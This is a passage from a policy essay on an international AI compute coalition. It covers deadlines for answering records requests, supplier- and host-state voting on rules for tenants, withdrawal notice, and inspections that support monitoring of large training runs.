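- Answer other members' requests for records within 60 days, or give a formal reason for refusing, such as a pending prosecution.

The last duty should also bind supplier states. Singapore requested server records in July 2025. Under a 60-day limit, it would have received the records or a formal refusal by September, about five months before its police had to decide on charges.

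Deciding what counts as a matter of use would be difficult. Renting chips to a Chinese company is plainly a use of them, but the United States would not let Malaysia and Indonesia vote to allow it. If supplier states kept control of the list of restricted buyers, hosts would have no vote on the question that affects their income most. They could still vote on rules for all tenants, such as how large a training run can be before it must be reported, what inspectors may see and who stores the results. To stop either group from imposing rules on the other, the coalition could require each rule to win a majority of suppliers and a majority of hosts.

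A host could leave after a year's notice, with inspections continuing during that year. It could turn the inspectors away earlier, but the other members would notice at once and could stop selling it chips.

This arrangement suits monitoring and verification much better than denial. The United States has little reason to offer hosts even a limited vote while its main goal is denial. It would have a better reason if it and China agreed to limit training, because hosts would then have to admit inspectors both governments trusted.
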